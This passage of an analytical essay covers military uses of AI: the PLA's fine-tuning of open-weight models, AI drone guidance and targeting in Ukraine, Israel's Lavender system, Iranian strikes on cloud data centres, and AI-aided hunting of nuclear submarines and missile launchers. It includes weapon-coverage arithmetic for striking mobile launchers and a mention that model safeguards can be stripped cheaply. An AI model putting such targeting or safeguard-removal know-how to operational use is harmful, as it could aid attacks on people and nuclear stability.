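
Once somebody downloads an open-weight model's parameters, the developer has no further contact with that copy and cannot recall it. At two bytes per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Engineers then fine-tune the model on military text, rarely retraining all of it. According to Cheung, Chinese researchers favour low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices that adjust the model's responses. They may also show the model pairs of good and bad answers to teach it to prefer the good ones. A NORINCO institute's patent, which Haver translates in part, describes this for a version of ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University.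 The institute proposed to draw training data from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images, technical intelligence and public sources, and to have military specialists check the examples.

Next they connect the model to internal documents. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use information that wasn't in its training data. The NORINCO patent includes a store of intelligence for this purpose, updated in real time. Document retrieval can matter more than fine-tuning. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, a Chinese paper, tested a model that picks out weapons, places and organisations in military text. The full system scored 83.2 out of 100 on a measure combining accuracy and completeness, compared with 73.5 without fine-tuning and 68.5 without document retrieval.

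Finally, they move the system onto a network with no outside connection. Engineers can shrink a model through quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. Even large models need little equipment by the standards of the AI industry. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, by chinatechnosphere, describes a model with more than 130 billion parameters that the Chinese company DataExa sells to the military. The model appears to need six Huawei chips to run, which fit in a single server.

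### How little computing it takes

The computing needed for training, C, is roughly six times the number of parameters, N, times the number of tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives the number of dialogue records but not their length. Suppose they came to 50 million tokens, or 500 per record. Then tuning a model of ChatBIT's size takes

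6 × 13 billion × 50 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

An Nvidia A100, a chip that went on sale in 2020, could do that much computation in about nine hours at 40% of its top speed. LoRA would need somewhat less. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Job | Operations | Multiple of the tuning job |
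|---|---|---|
| Tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Training the same model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²² | 20,000 |
| Training Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 130 million |

If Grok 4's training took 100 days, the machines that trained it could have done the tuning in less than a tenth of a second. The 50 million tokens are an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because 64 A100s would still finish within a week with a thousand times as much text.

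A military can tune an open-weight model on one server in an ordinary office, which satellites couldn't identify, whereas a frontier training run needs a data centre that they can spot. Tracking chip sales wouldn't help much either, since a military that can't buy eight chips openly can borrow them from a university. Heavy use is harder to hide, because an army that gave a large model to a million soldiers, or ran thousands of AI agents at once, would need a data centre.

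The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see how it is used on other people's machines. Anthropic discovered the Chinese hacking campaign of 2025 because the hackers' commands passed through its servers. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the victims might have noticed the break-ins, but no AI company would have seen the commands. Most of what foreigners know about the PLA's models comes from tenders, patents and journal articles published by Chinese institutions, and Beijing could restrict all three.

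### Too weak to matter, or impossible to stop

One explanation for foreign tolerance of this work is that it doesn't matter much. ChatBIT was a small model that slightly outperformed another small model. Much of what the PLA has asked for since is clerical or medical. PLA researchers complain that language models invent things, and some warn that relying on them in command systems could be catastrophic. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

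The nature of open-weight models also suggests that adapting them cannot amount to a strategic AI bid. Fine-tuning can make a model much better at a particular job, but its general ability still depends mostly on the underlying model, which everyone else can also download. If the PLA builds a planning tool on Qwen, the Pentagon can study the same Qwen. This approach seems unlikely to give anyone lasting control over rivals, and nothing in the published tenders resembles intelligence recursion.

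Models that trail the frontier can still do harm, and American officials have reason to doubt that the lag is large enough to be reassuring, at least in hacking. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Zhipu's founder had suggested that a Chinese model of this class would arrive in early 2027, well after that report. The committee adds that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites public reports that the hackers who broke into several South Korean banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

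A hospital that hasn't installed last spring's security updates is about as exposed to attacks using a model five months behind the frontier as to attacks using the best one. For this reason, CNAS argued in June that Chinese systems should be judged by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. The lag is therefore decent evidence that the work is not a bid for dominance, but it does little to show that the work is safe.

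The other explanation is that rivals tolerate each other's use of open-weight models in defence work because they have no choice. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 people had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Sabotaging Alibaba's next training run would not remove any of them, let alone a copy on an isolated PLA server.

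American policy looks like that of a government in this position. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale, according to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The six include the makers of all four model families in the PLA's May notice. In October Washington told its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). The House chairmen want to extend such restrictions to other Chinese models in federal contract work and critical infrastructure. These measures protect American systems or are meant to slow the next Chinese model, but none of them would stop the PLA from using the models it has.

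If Washington tolerated these models mainly because they were weak, it should have threatened something stronger once Zhipu's model approached Mythos Preview. It had made no such threat in public by early December. Three months is a short time, and any covert action would not be visible, but it seems more likely that Washington tolerates models that are good at hacking because it cannot stop them. It may not care about the ones that fill in medical records.

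A state that wanted to interfere with an open-weight model would have to do so before its release, while the parameters are in only a few data centres. It would be attacking a commercial product. The Qwen family, for example, is on the PLA's list for its command servers, but Airbnb also runs customised Qwen models for customer support in the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would keep the parameters in fewer places, making them easier to sabotage, but American testers could no longer download the models to find out what they can do.

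## Battlefield AI in Ukraine and Gaza

The Chinese military's tenders show what it would like to have. Ukraine, Israel and the United States have used AI in war, much of it in public view, so their rivals have had time to object. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where the war was still going on in early December 2026, when American, European and Ukrainian officials met to prepare for peace talks (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*).

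### Delta and automatic target recognition

Delta is the software Ukrainian commanders use to follow the fighting. It combines drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and soldiers' reports on one digital map of friendly and enemy positions. A Ukrainian officer quoted by NATO Allied Command Transformation called it "Google for military", because one login gives access to a suite of tools. A military technology group called Aerorozvidka first developed it in 2015, and the armed forces adopted it at every level in August 2025.

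Ukrainian units upload video of their drone strikes to Delta, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, check the footage. Verified hits earn points that a unit can spend on new equipment. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that the monthly total rose from about 105,800 hits in January 2026 to 257,264 in October. A hit means the drone reached its target, whether or not it destroyed it. The total leaves out misses, so it gives no hit rate, and it doesn't separate drones that people steered all the way from drones that used AI.

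AI has a larger role in Avengers, a system that searches the drone video for enemy equipment. Its developers trained a neural network on about five million battlefield frames, most of them from Delta, in which people had marked the tanks, guns, soldiers and drones. The network now marks similar objects in new footage. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, the system detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in the video and takes 2.2 seconds to detect each item.

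The 70% figure is hard to judge because the ministry's announcement gives no false-alarm rate, and a system could find most tanks while also marking many tractors as tanks. Coverage also looks limited. Avengers processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, while Delta carries more than 75,000 a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. If both figures count streams in the same way, the AI examines roughly one stream in twenty.

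### Drones that finish the flight alone

The most common strike drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers disrupt the radio link with noise, and a drone that loses the link just before impact usually misses.

AI guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot selects a target while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that drones cover 100 to 1,000 metres this way. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, found that drones could recognise targets from about one kilometre away in combat and two in ideal conditions. Other software lets a drone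 navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored maps.

These models are tiny compared with the ones MAIM is about. CSIS found Ukrainian companies training small models on small datasets, often starting from open-source software, so that the models would run on cheap chips. Sabotaging a frontier training run would not stop these companies.

Published hit rates come mostly from people with a stake in the technology. The Christian Science Monitor carried a Ukrainian official's estimate from July 2024. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* quotes the president of Shield AI, an American company that sells guidance software.

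| Where the figures appeared | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50%, and as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | An official's estimate and forecast |
| CSIS | About 10–20% | About 70–80% | Interviews with officials and manufacturers |
| Aviation Week | Not given | 75% or more | The company's claim about its own product |

If CSIS's figures are right, an attacker that needed five to ten drones for each hit now needs one or two. No controlled trial supports those figures, though Ukraine's Ministry of Defence ran a modest one in September 2026. Seven manufacturers each had to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that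 six of the seven passed by hitting the target in at least two of three attempts. This is a weak test of reliability, because a drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. The ministry's account also doesn't mention jamming.

Pilots disagree about how well AI targeting works. One told Reuters about a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it" (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025)). Another, whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. The September test suggests that the better products have improved on this.

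Few Ukrainian drones had AI guidance until recently. Kyiv ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000, or half a percent, definitely had it. The ministry now wants it on every front-line drone and says that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold during 2026, without giving the starting number. A defence source told Janes in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, mostly with AI guidance. The Hornet flies more than 200 kilometres and can detect, track and attack a target by itself.

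Eric Schmidt founded Perennial Autonomy, the Hornet's manufacturer, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). He also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which lists drones both as weapons to adopt and as possible superweapons. A Russian official could fairly ask him which category the Hornet belongs in. At present it is plainly a weapon to adopt and not a superweapon, since Russia is still fighting.

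Ukraine's Ministry of Defence maintains that a human always decides whether to strike. But when it opened its training data to companies, it described two common uses for the resulting models. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone completes the approach. In the other, a drone enters a set area, detects a target on its own and acts "in accordance with the mission logic" (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). The ministry did not explain when a human decides in the second case, and observers on the ground could not tell by watching the drone.

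The same techniques also protect cities. Chomsky, in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*, describes an interceptor that automates 95% of the work of shooting down an attack drone. An operator chooses the target and gives the order, and the interceptor guides itself to the target. A rule against self-guiding drones would therefore ban some of Ukraine's air defence along with the Hornet.

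Russian forces have often avoided jamming by simpler means. Some of their drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes the use of these drones against Ukrainian supply routes, together with glide bombs and the Geran-2, Russia's version of an Iranian attack drone. Russia has also pursued autonomy. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that a small Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using a Chinese computer module built around an Nvidia chip. The agency has an interest in publicising foreign parts in Russian weapons, and its account doesn't establish how well the V2U works.

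### Who gets to train on the war

Ukraine has begun to share its combat data with companies and allies. In January 2026 it opened the Dataroom, a secure system built with Palantir, where Ukrainian defence companies can train and test their models (Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). More than 100 companies use it, mainly to develop ways to intercept drones. A second platform, Avengers Labs, gives access to the five million marked frames.

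Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs on 24 August, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). Averre reports that 92 British companies applied and 12 were accepted, and that Denmark's military signed up on 18 November. The British companies can train models on the data, but it stays inside Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). An American company, Enabled Intelligence, plans to train drone software on half a million hours of footage from the war (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*).

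A model trained on thousands of pictures of Russian tanks clearly has a military purpose, unlike Mythos or the models behind GenAI.mil. Knowing that purpose does little to help Russia stop the work, because copies of the trained model can run in British and Danish laboratories as well as in Kyiv, and attacking a British or Danish laboratory would mean attacking a NATO member. Sharing the data also makes it less useful for a strategic AI bid, because no single country has exclusive use of it.

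### What Gospel and Lavender reportedly did

Israel's best-known systems are used earlier in the targeting process, to propose what or whom to attack. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes Gospel and Lavender as data-processing systems that draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Most of what outsiders know about their use in Gaza comes from Yuval Abraham's reporting for +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call.

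Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the new system produced 100 a day. Israeli forces attacked half of those.

In April 2024 Abraham reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and described Lavender, a system that flags people as suspected militants. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, such as belonging to certain messaging groups or often changing phones, and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the score above which someone counted as a suspect, so the number of suspects depended partly on that choice. At its peak, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

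The same officers said that the army approved Lavender for broad use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that it was right about 90% of the time. If the 10% error rate held across all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. That estimate doesn't include the neighbours and relatives whom the strikes killed. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was male. At that rate, a single officer could have gone through the whole list in about 206 hours. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", reported when a suspect had gone home. The sources said that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant in the first weeks of the war.

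The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Nobody outside the military has been able to audit the list. But a senior officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, told a conference in Tel Aviv in February 2023 that machine learning had helped find Hamas commanders in 2021. The officer's statement makes a flat denial hard to accept, but it does not confirm the 37,000 or 20-second figures, which rest on anonymous testimony.

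Microsoft's partial withdrawal in 2025 concerned a different activity, surveillance. That August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, partly in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the story. The company cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, citing its rule against mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

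Microsoft based its review on its own business records and did not look at the customer's data, so it depended on journalists to learn what the service was for. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands and planned to transfer them to Amazon. As with the Pentagon and Anthropic, a supplier that objected risked losing the customer but little else.

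### The 2026 war with Iran

Less is known about AI's role in choosing targets during the American and Israeli war with Iran, whose opening strikes on 28 February 2026 killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The US military had Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to recognise targets automatically in battlefield data. It very probably still had Claude, because President Trump's ban on it was only a day old. The availability of these tools does not show which targets they proposed or how closely officers checked those targets.

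In retaliation, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates before dawn on 1 March, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, citing the data-centre research group Uptime Institute, calls this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026)). About 60 AWS services in the region failed or were disrupted, and customers lost access to banking, payments and food delivery.

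Iran's Fars news agency later claimed that the attacks were deliberate and that the sites had supported enemy military and intelligence activity. heise online's *Iran* notes that nobody could verify this and that it might be an excuse invented after accidental hits. Some doubt is reasonable, since the drones were part of a barrage against several Gulf states. The damage in Bahrain could easily have been accidental, but two direct hits on separate Amazon sites in one morning are hard to put down to chance.

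The stated reason is somewhat plausible because the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes. This doesn't show that Claude was running in the buildings Iran hit, and the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Iran also threatened other data centres across the region.

These strikes are the closest thing yet to the physical attacks on MAIM's escalation ladder, but they were not an attempt to stop anyone from developing AI. Iran was already at war, and said it objected to what the data centres were doing for its enemies at the time. Fars's reported explanation did not include a demand that the United States give up a model or a training run. Destroying a site that runs finished models delays the next model only if the site also trains it.

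The attacks offer some evidence that sabotage is feasible. Fairly cheap drones put two large commercial data centres out of action, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that such buildings are easy to damage. The attacks also weaken the hope that a state would spare data centres serving ordinary consumers. An enemy that wants to hurt an army has a reason to hit its cloud supplier, and may not check which customers each building serves.

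### Whether silence amounts to consent

Elsewhere, objections to wartime AI have mostly been legal and humanitarian. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in April 2024 that he was deeply troubled by reports of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza. Human rights groups asked whether a 20-second check of a target could meet an army's duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. The debate about Ukraine has raised similar questions, and UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents it as a conflict between ethics and national survival. Critics have called for restraint, investigations or a ban on certain weapons, but they have not treated Delta or Lavender as a bid for lasting control over other countries.

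Governments at war do not tolerate each other's weapons. Russia jams Ukraine's drones and bombs the factories that make them, and would do so even if the drones contained no AI. It has also threatened suppliers abroad. CNN reported in July 2024 that American intelligence had discovered a Russian plot to kill the head of Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer. Rheinmetall was then best known in Ukraine for shells and armoured vehicles, so the plot is evidence of how Russia treats Ukraine's suppliers, not of a campaign against AI. China has banned sales of key drone and electronic parts to Ukraine, according to CSIS, but drones need motors and cameras whether a person or AI steers them.

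Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, found a similar pattern in a workshop on future wars. She expects escalation to depend on the target, the damage and the casualties, not on whether a weapon uses AI. Asked how to stop an imaginary attack by masses of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region, participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to physical strikes. Experts in a workshop risk nothing by showing restraint, but Russia's conduct also fits her conclusion.

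Acceptance is the best-supported of the three causes of toleration for self-guiding drones, because Russia is trying to build them too. Moscow could not easily argue that a technique used in its own V2U drone justifies sabotage in California. Inability matters more for the foreign companies that help Ukraine. Russia could try to attack Palantir or Perennial Autonomy in the United States, but doing so would risk a much larger war, and the software already on thousands of drones would keep working. Indifference probably explains why China has made no comparable threat over Gaza, since Lavender sorted the residents of one small territory and posed no danger to Beijing.

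A state that wanted to keep its battlefield AI could argue that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have set a precedent. Armies have openly used target recognition and self-guiding weapons for years, and no rival has cited the AI itself as a reason for sabotage. Other governments have copied the methods or paid for access to the data. If one of them later called the same technology intolerable, rivals could point to its own conduct.

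Silence during a war is weak evidence of consent. The UN's International Law Commission addressed a related question in 2018, concluding that a state's failure to object can show that it accepts a practice as law only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Few governments meet both conditions here. Russia had far more serious disputes with Ukraine than the software in Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's allies were not going to criticize a country they were arming, and distant powers had no pressing reason to speak. Some protests may also have been private.

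The reply defeats an argument based on silence alone, but Russia, a rival, has also acted by trying to field the V2U. That effort supports a narrow precedent for small guidance models in a conventional war. It does not protect the much larger systems on which armies increasingly rely, and for those Iran set a different precedent with its attacks on Amazon. A government that runs military AI in a commercial data centre can expect its next enemy to cite those attacks.

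## AI tracking and hacking as threats to nuclear forces

Engineers could adapt the kind of software that finds tanks in drone video to find the trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Russia treats Ukraine's tank-finding software as an ordinary battlefield weapon, but it would probably see a system that tracked its missile launchers as a threat to its survival, because those launchers help deter other nuclear powers from attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues include such a system among possible superweapons.

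A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. It succeeds only if the victim can't meaningfully retaliate. Whether AI could make a successful strike possible is disputed, and much of the evidence is classified.

### Why nuclear weapons have to hide

A state can protect its nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, by hiding them, or by having so many that some will survive. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that silos no longer offer much protection because missiles have become so accurate. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance by 2017. In their model of an attack on 200 silos, two 1985 warheads per silo left 42 standing. Two modern warheads per silo left none, provided the attacker could quickly use spare missiles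 to replace any that failed after launch. The trend toward more vulnerable silos is clear enough, although the model does not account for the victim firing its missiles before the warheads land.

The remaining option is to hide the weapons. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China also have missile submarines, and they carry other missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases in a crisis and move between concealed sites.

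Concealment protects nuclear forces well, but a submarine or missile truck is easy to destroy once an enemy knows where it is. A breakthrough in detection could therefore expose a whole force almost overnight. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy for this reason, and add that the owner might not learn that its forces could now be found.

### Finding submarines

The United States has found hidden missile submarines before. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the US Navy laid hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed to listen for Soviet submarines. In one layer of deep water, changes in temperature and pressure keep bending sound back towards the same depth, so it can stay clear for hundreds of miles. The hydrophones gave the rough positions of Soviet submarines passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American attack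 submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with submarines they were trailing.

Moscow discovered the problem in the late 1960s and, according to Lieber and Press, took more than ten years to develop good countermeasures. It built submarines whose longer-range missiles allowed them to stay in defended waters near home. The Soviet Union had tolerated the surveillance mostly because it could not stop it.

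Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, largely admired Long and Green's work but predicted that sceptics would object to its frequent use of "could" and "likely". Long and Green have little choice but to hedge, since most of the record on intercepted signals is still secret. They also take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

Modern submarines are much quieter than older ones, so a hunter would have to combine several faint clues. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described how AI might do this, though he doubts the argument. A steel hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine can leave a small surface wake that a radar satellite might detect. Software could combine these signs with sonar and intercepted messages, and underwater drones could follow any submarine it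 found.

Researchers disagree about whether new technology will make missile submarines easier to find. A project led by Roger Bradbury, which looked 30 years ahead, concluded that the submarines' advantages were "likely to evaporate", according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020). In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concluded that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The only real improvement he found came from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, and he judged even that to be incremental.

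Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that better software might do little to help navies find submarines. A program set to detect fainter sounds will also raise more false alarms, and it can't fully make up for a quieter submarine in a noisier sea. The range at which submarines can detect one another appears to be shrinking despite better processing. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain near home than off an enemy's coast, so they should help a navy protect its own submarines sooner than they help it find another country's. Stefanick expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

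Sanchez and Stefanick make the stronger case, because the limits they describe come from the ocean and more computing doesn't remove them. But their findings are more reassuring for the United States than for China. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. China's submarines are easier to hear and leave from ports close to American allies. They depend on ships, aircraft and mines to keep enemy submarine hunters away, and Chinese planners can't be sure that this protection would last through a long war.

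### Following a missile launcher

The usual evidence that mobile launchers are safe comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green think this is a poor guide to a nuclear war. The United States had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places. Iraqi crews got their orders by landline or courier, so eavesdroppers had nothing to intercept. The pilots also carried conventional bombs, so they had to find each launcher's exact location.

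A nuclear missile crew would probably need to stay in closer touch with its commanders, and it travels in a conspicuous group. A Soviet SS-25 with its launcher weighed more than 100 tons, which ruled out many roads, and it moved with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards. Any radio messages between these vehicles could reveal the missile's location.

Tracking mobile missile launchers would begin in peacetime, when intelligence agencies map the bases, the usable roads and the places where crews practise hiding. In a crisis, radar satellites would search for moving trucks, even at night and through cloud. Intercepted radio signals would narrow the search, and a drone would check whether a suspicious truck is a launcher.

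Lieber and Press modelled a hunt for mobile missile launchers in North Korea. If the United States and its allies shared their radar satellites, one could pass over as often as every 24 minutes. Drones flying outside the border could watch 54% of the roads, and adding four stealthy drones inside the country raised the figure to 97%. This is good evidence that a small country with weak air defences has a serious problem. It is weaker evidence about China or Russia, which are far larger and could shoot down many of the drones. Launchers may also be hidden under bridges on the roads that drones can watch.

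AI would mainly save time in finding missile launchers. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. Militaries also have plenty of pictures for training a recognition system, since China parades its launchers through Beijing. If software checked each image as it arrived, a commander could learn of a sighting within minutes.

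### What a few minutes are worth

Suppose that a launcher drives at 30 km/h and that a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. Both figures are assumptions, and the real lethal radius depends on the warhead's power and the launcher's toughness. If the attacker doesn't know which way the launcher went, it could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed, v, multiplied by the time since the last sighting, t. With a lethal radius r, the number of weapons, N, needed to cover that circle is at least

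N ≥ πv²t² ÷ πr² = (vt ÷ r)²

After 20 minutes the launcher may have gone 10 km, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 km². Each warhead covers about 28 km², so the attacker needs at least 12 weapons, and in practice more, because the areas they cover must overlap to leave no gaps. After 5 minutes the circle is only about 20 km² and one weapon is enough. Against 100 launchers, the attacker would need 100 weapons after 5 minutes and at least 1,200 after 20 minutes.

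A submarine-launched missile fired on a low path takes 10 minutes to reach a target 2,000 km away, according to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026). A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Distance the launcher could have driven | Area to cover | Minimum number of weapons |
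|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 km² | 1 |
| 15 minutes (a 5-minute-old sighting and a 10-minute flight) | 7.5 km | 177 km² | 7 |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 12 |
| 35 minutes (a 5-minute-old sighting and a 30-minute flight) | 17.5 km | 962 km² | 35 |

Fast image analysis is therefore enough for a one-weapon attack only if the attacker can also correct the missile's aim in flight. The US Air Force has worked to shorten the delay before launch. A 1988 analysis cited by Long and Green found that improved procedures could give ten Minuteman missiles new targets in just under 12 minutes, and later upgrades introduced such improvements.

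Roads make the attacker's task much easier by limiting where a launcher can go. After 20 minutes, a launcher confined to one road with no junctions could be anywhere along a 20 km stretch. Each warhead covers 6 km of road, so four could cover the whole stretch. Every junction increases the number of warheads needed, so years of mapping may matter as much as a fast algorithm on the day of the attack.

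### How a weaker state can stay hidden

The same arithmetic shows how easily a defender can respond. A launcher that drives at 60 km/h quadruples the area, so the attacker needs at least 45 weapons after 20 minutes. Three convincing decoys for each real launcher also quadruple the number of targets. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the interview, suggested covering roads with netting. In a war, a defender could also attack the satellites overhead. At sea, a navy can jam sonar or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers.

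Lieber and Press doubt that these measures will be enough. The hunter is usually the richer country, and the defender has to defeat all of the hunter's sensors, including ones the defender doesn't know about. Some countermeasures also create weaknesses. A launcher crew that keeps radio silence is harder to find but easier to cut off from its commanders. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) questioned whether a proposed American radar system could follow China's launchers continuously, but concluded that their survival was not guaranteed. Long and Green object that Li considered only radar satellites and left out intercepted signals, stealthy drones and ground sensors.

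AI might even help the side that is hiding its forces. The analyst Edward Geist argues that AI could be a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception, according to *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025). Geist thinks this would help nuclear deterrence hold. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, borrow the phrase for their list of possible superweapons. A rival could therefore be alarmed by AI that hides missiles as well as by AI that finds them.

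The attacker's worst problem is that it has to succeed almost everywhere at once. If it has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of destroying all of them. At 95% each, the chance is below 1%, and on average five launchers survive. In practice, failures would tend to cluster, because a decoy that fools the software once will probably fool it again. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the attacker. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy.

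In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified history quoted by Long and Green, the standard was to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the Soviet force. That might have reduced the damage from a war that had already begun, but it would not have allowed the United States to disarm the Soviet Union and escape retaliation.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that a disarming strike is very hard today but thinks the main obstacle is cost. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then afford huge constellations of radar and laser satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of missile interceptors, while a rival would still pay today's price for each new silo or launcher.

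Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads account for about half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, parts and production would also have to become much cheaper, which Pimpale expects but can't yet demonstrate. Cheap satellites also wouldn't change how sound travels through the sea. Still, MAIM's proponents worry about a lead large enough to speed up every kind of engineering at once, and Lalwani conceded that a very fast takeoff in AI "could really change the calculus".

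### Breaking into warning and command networks

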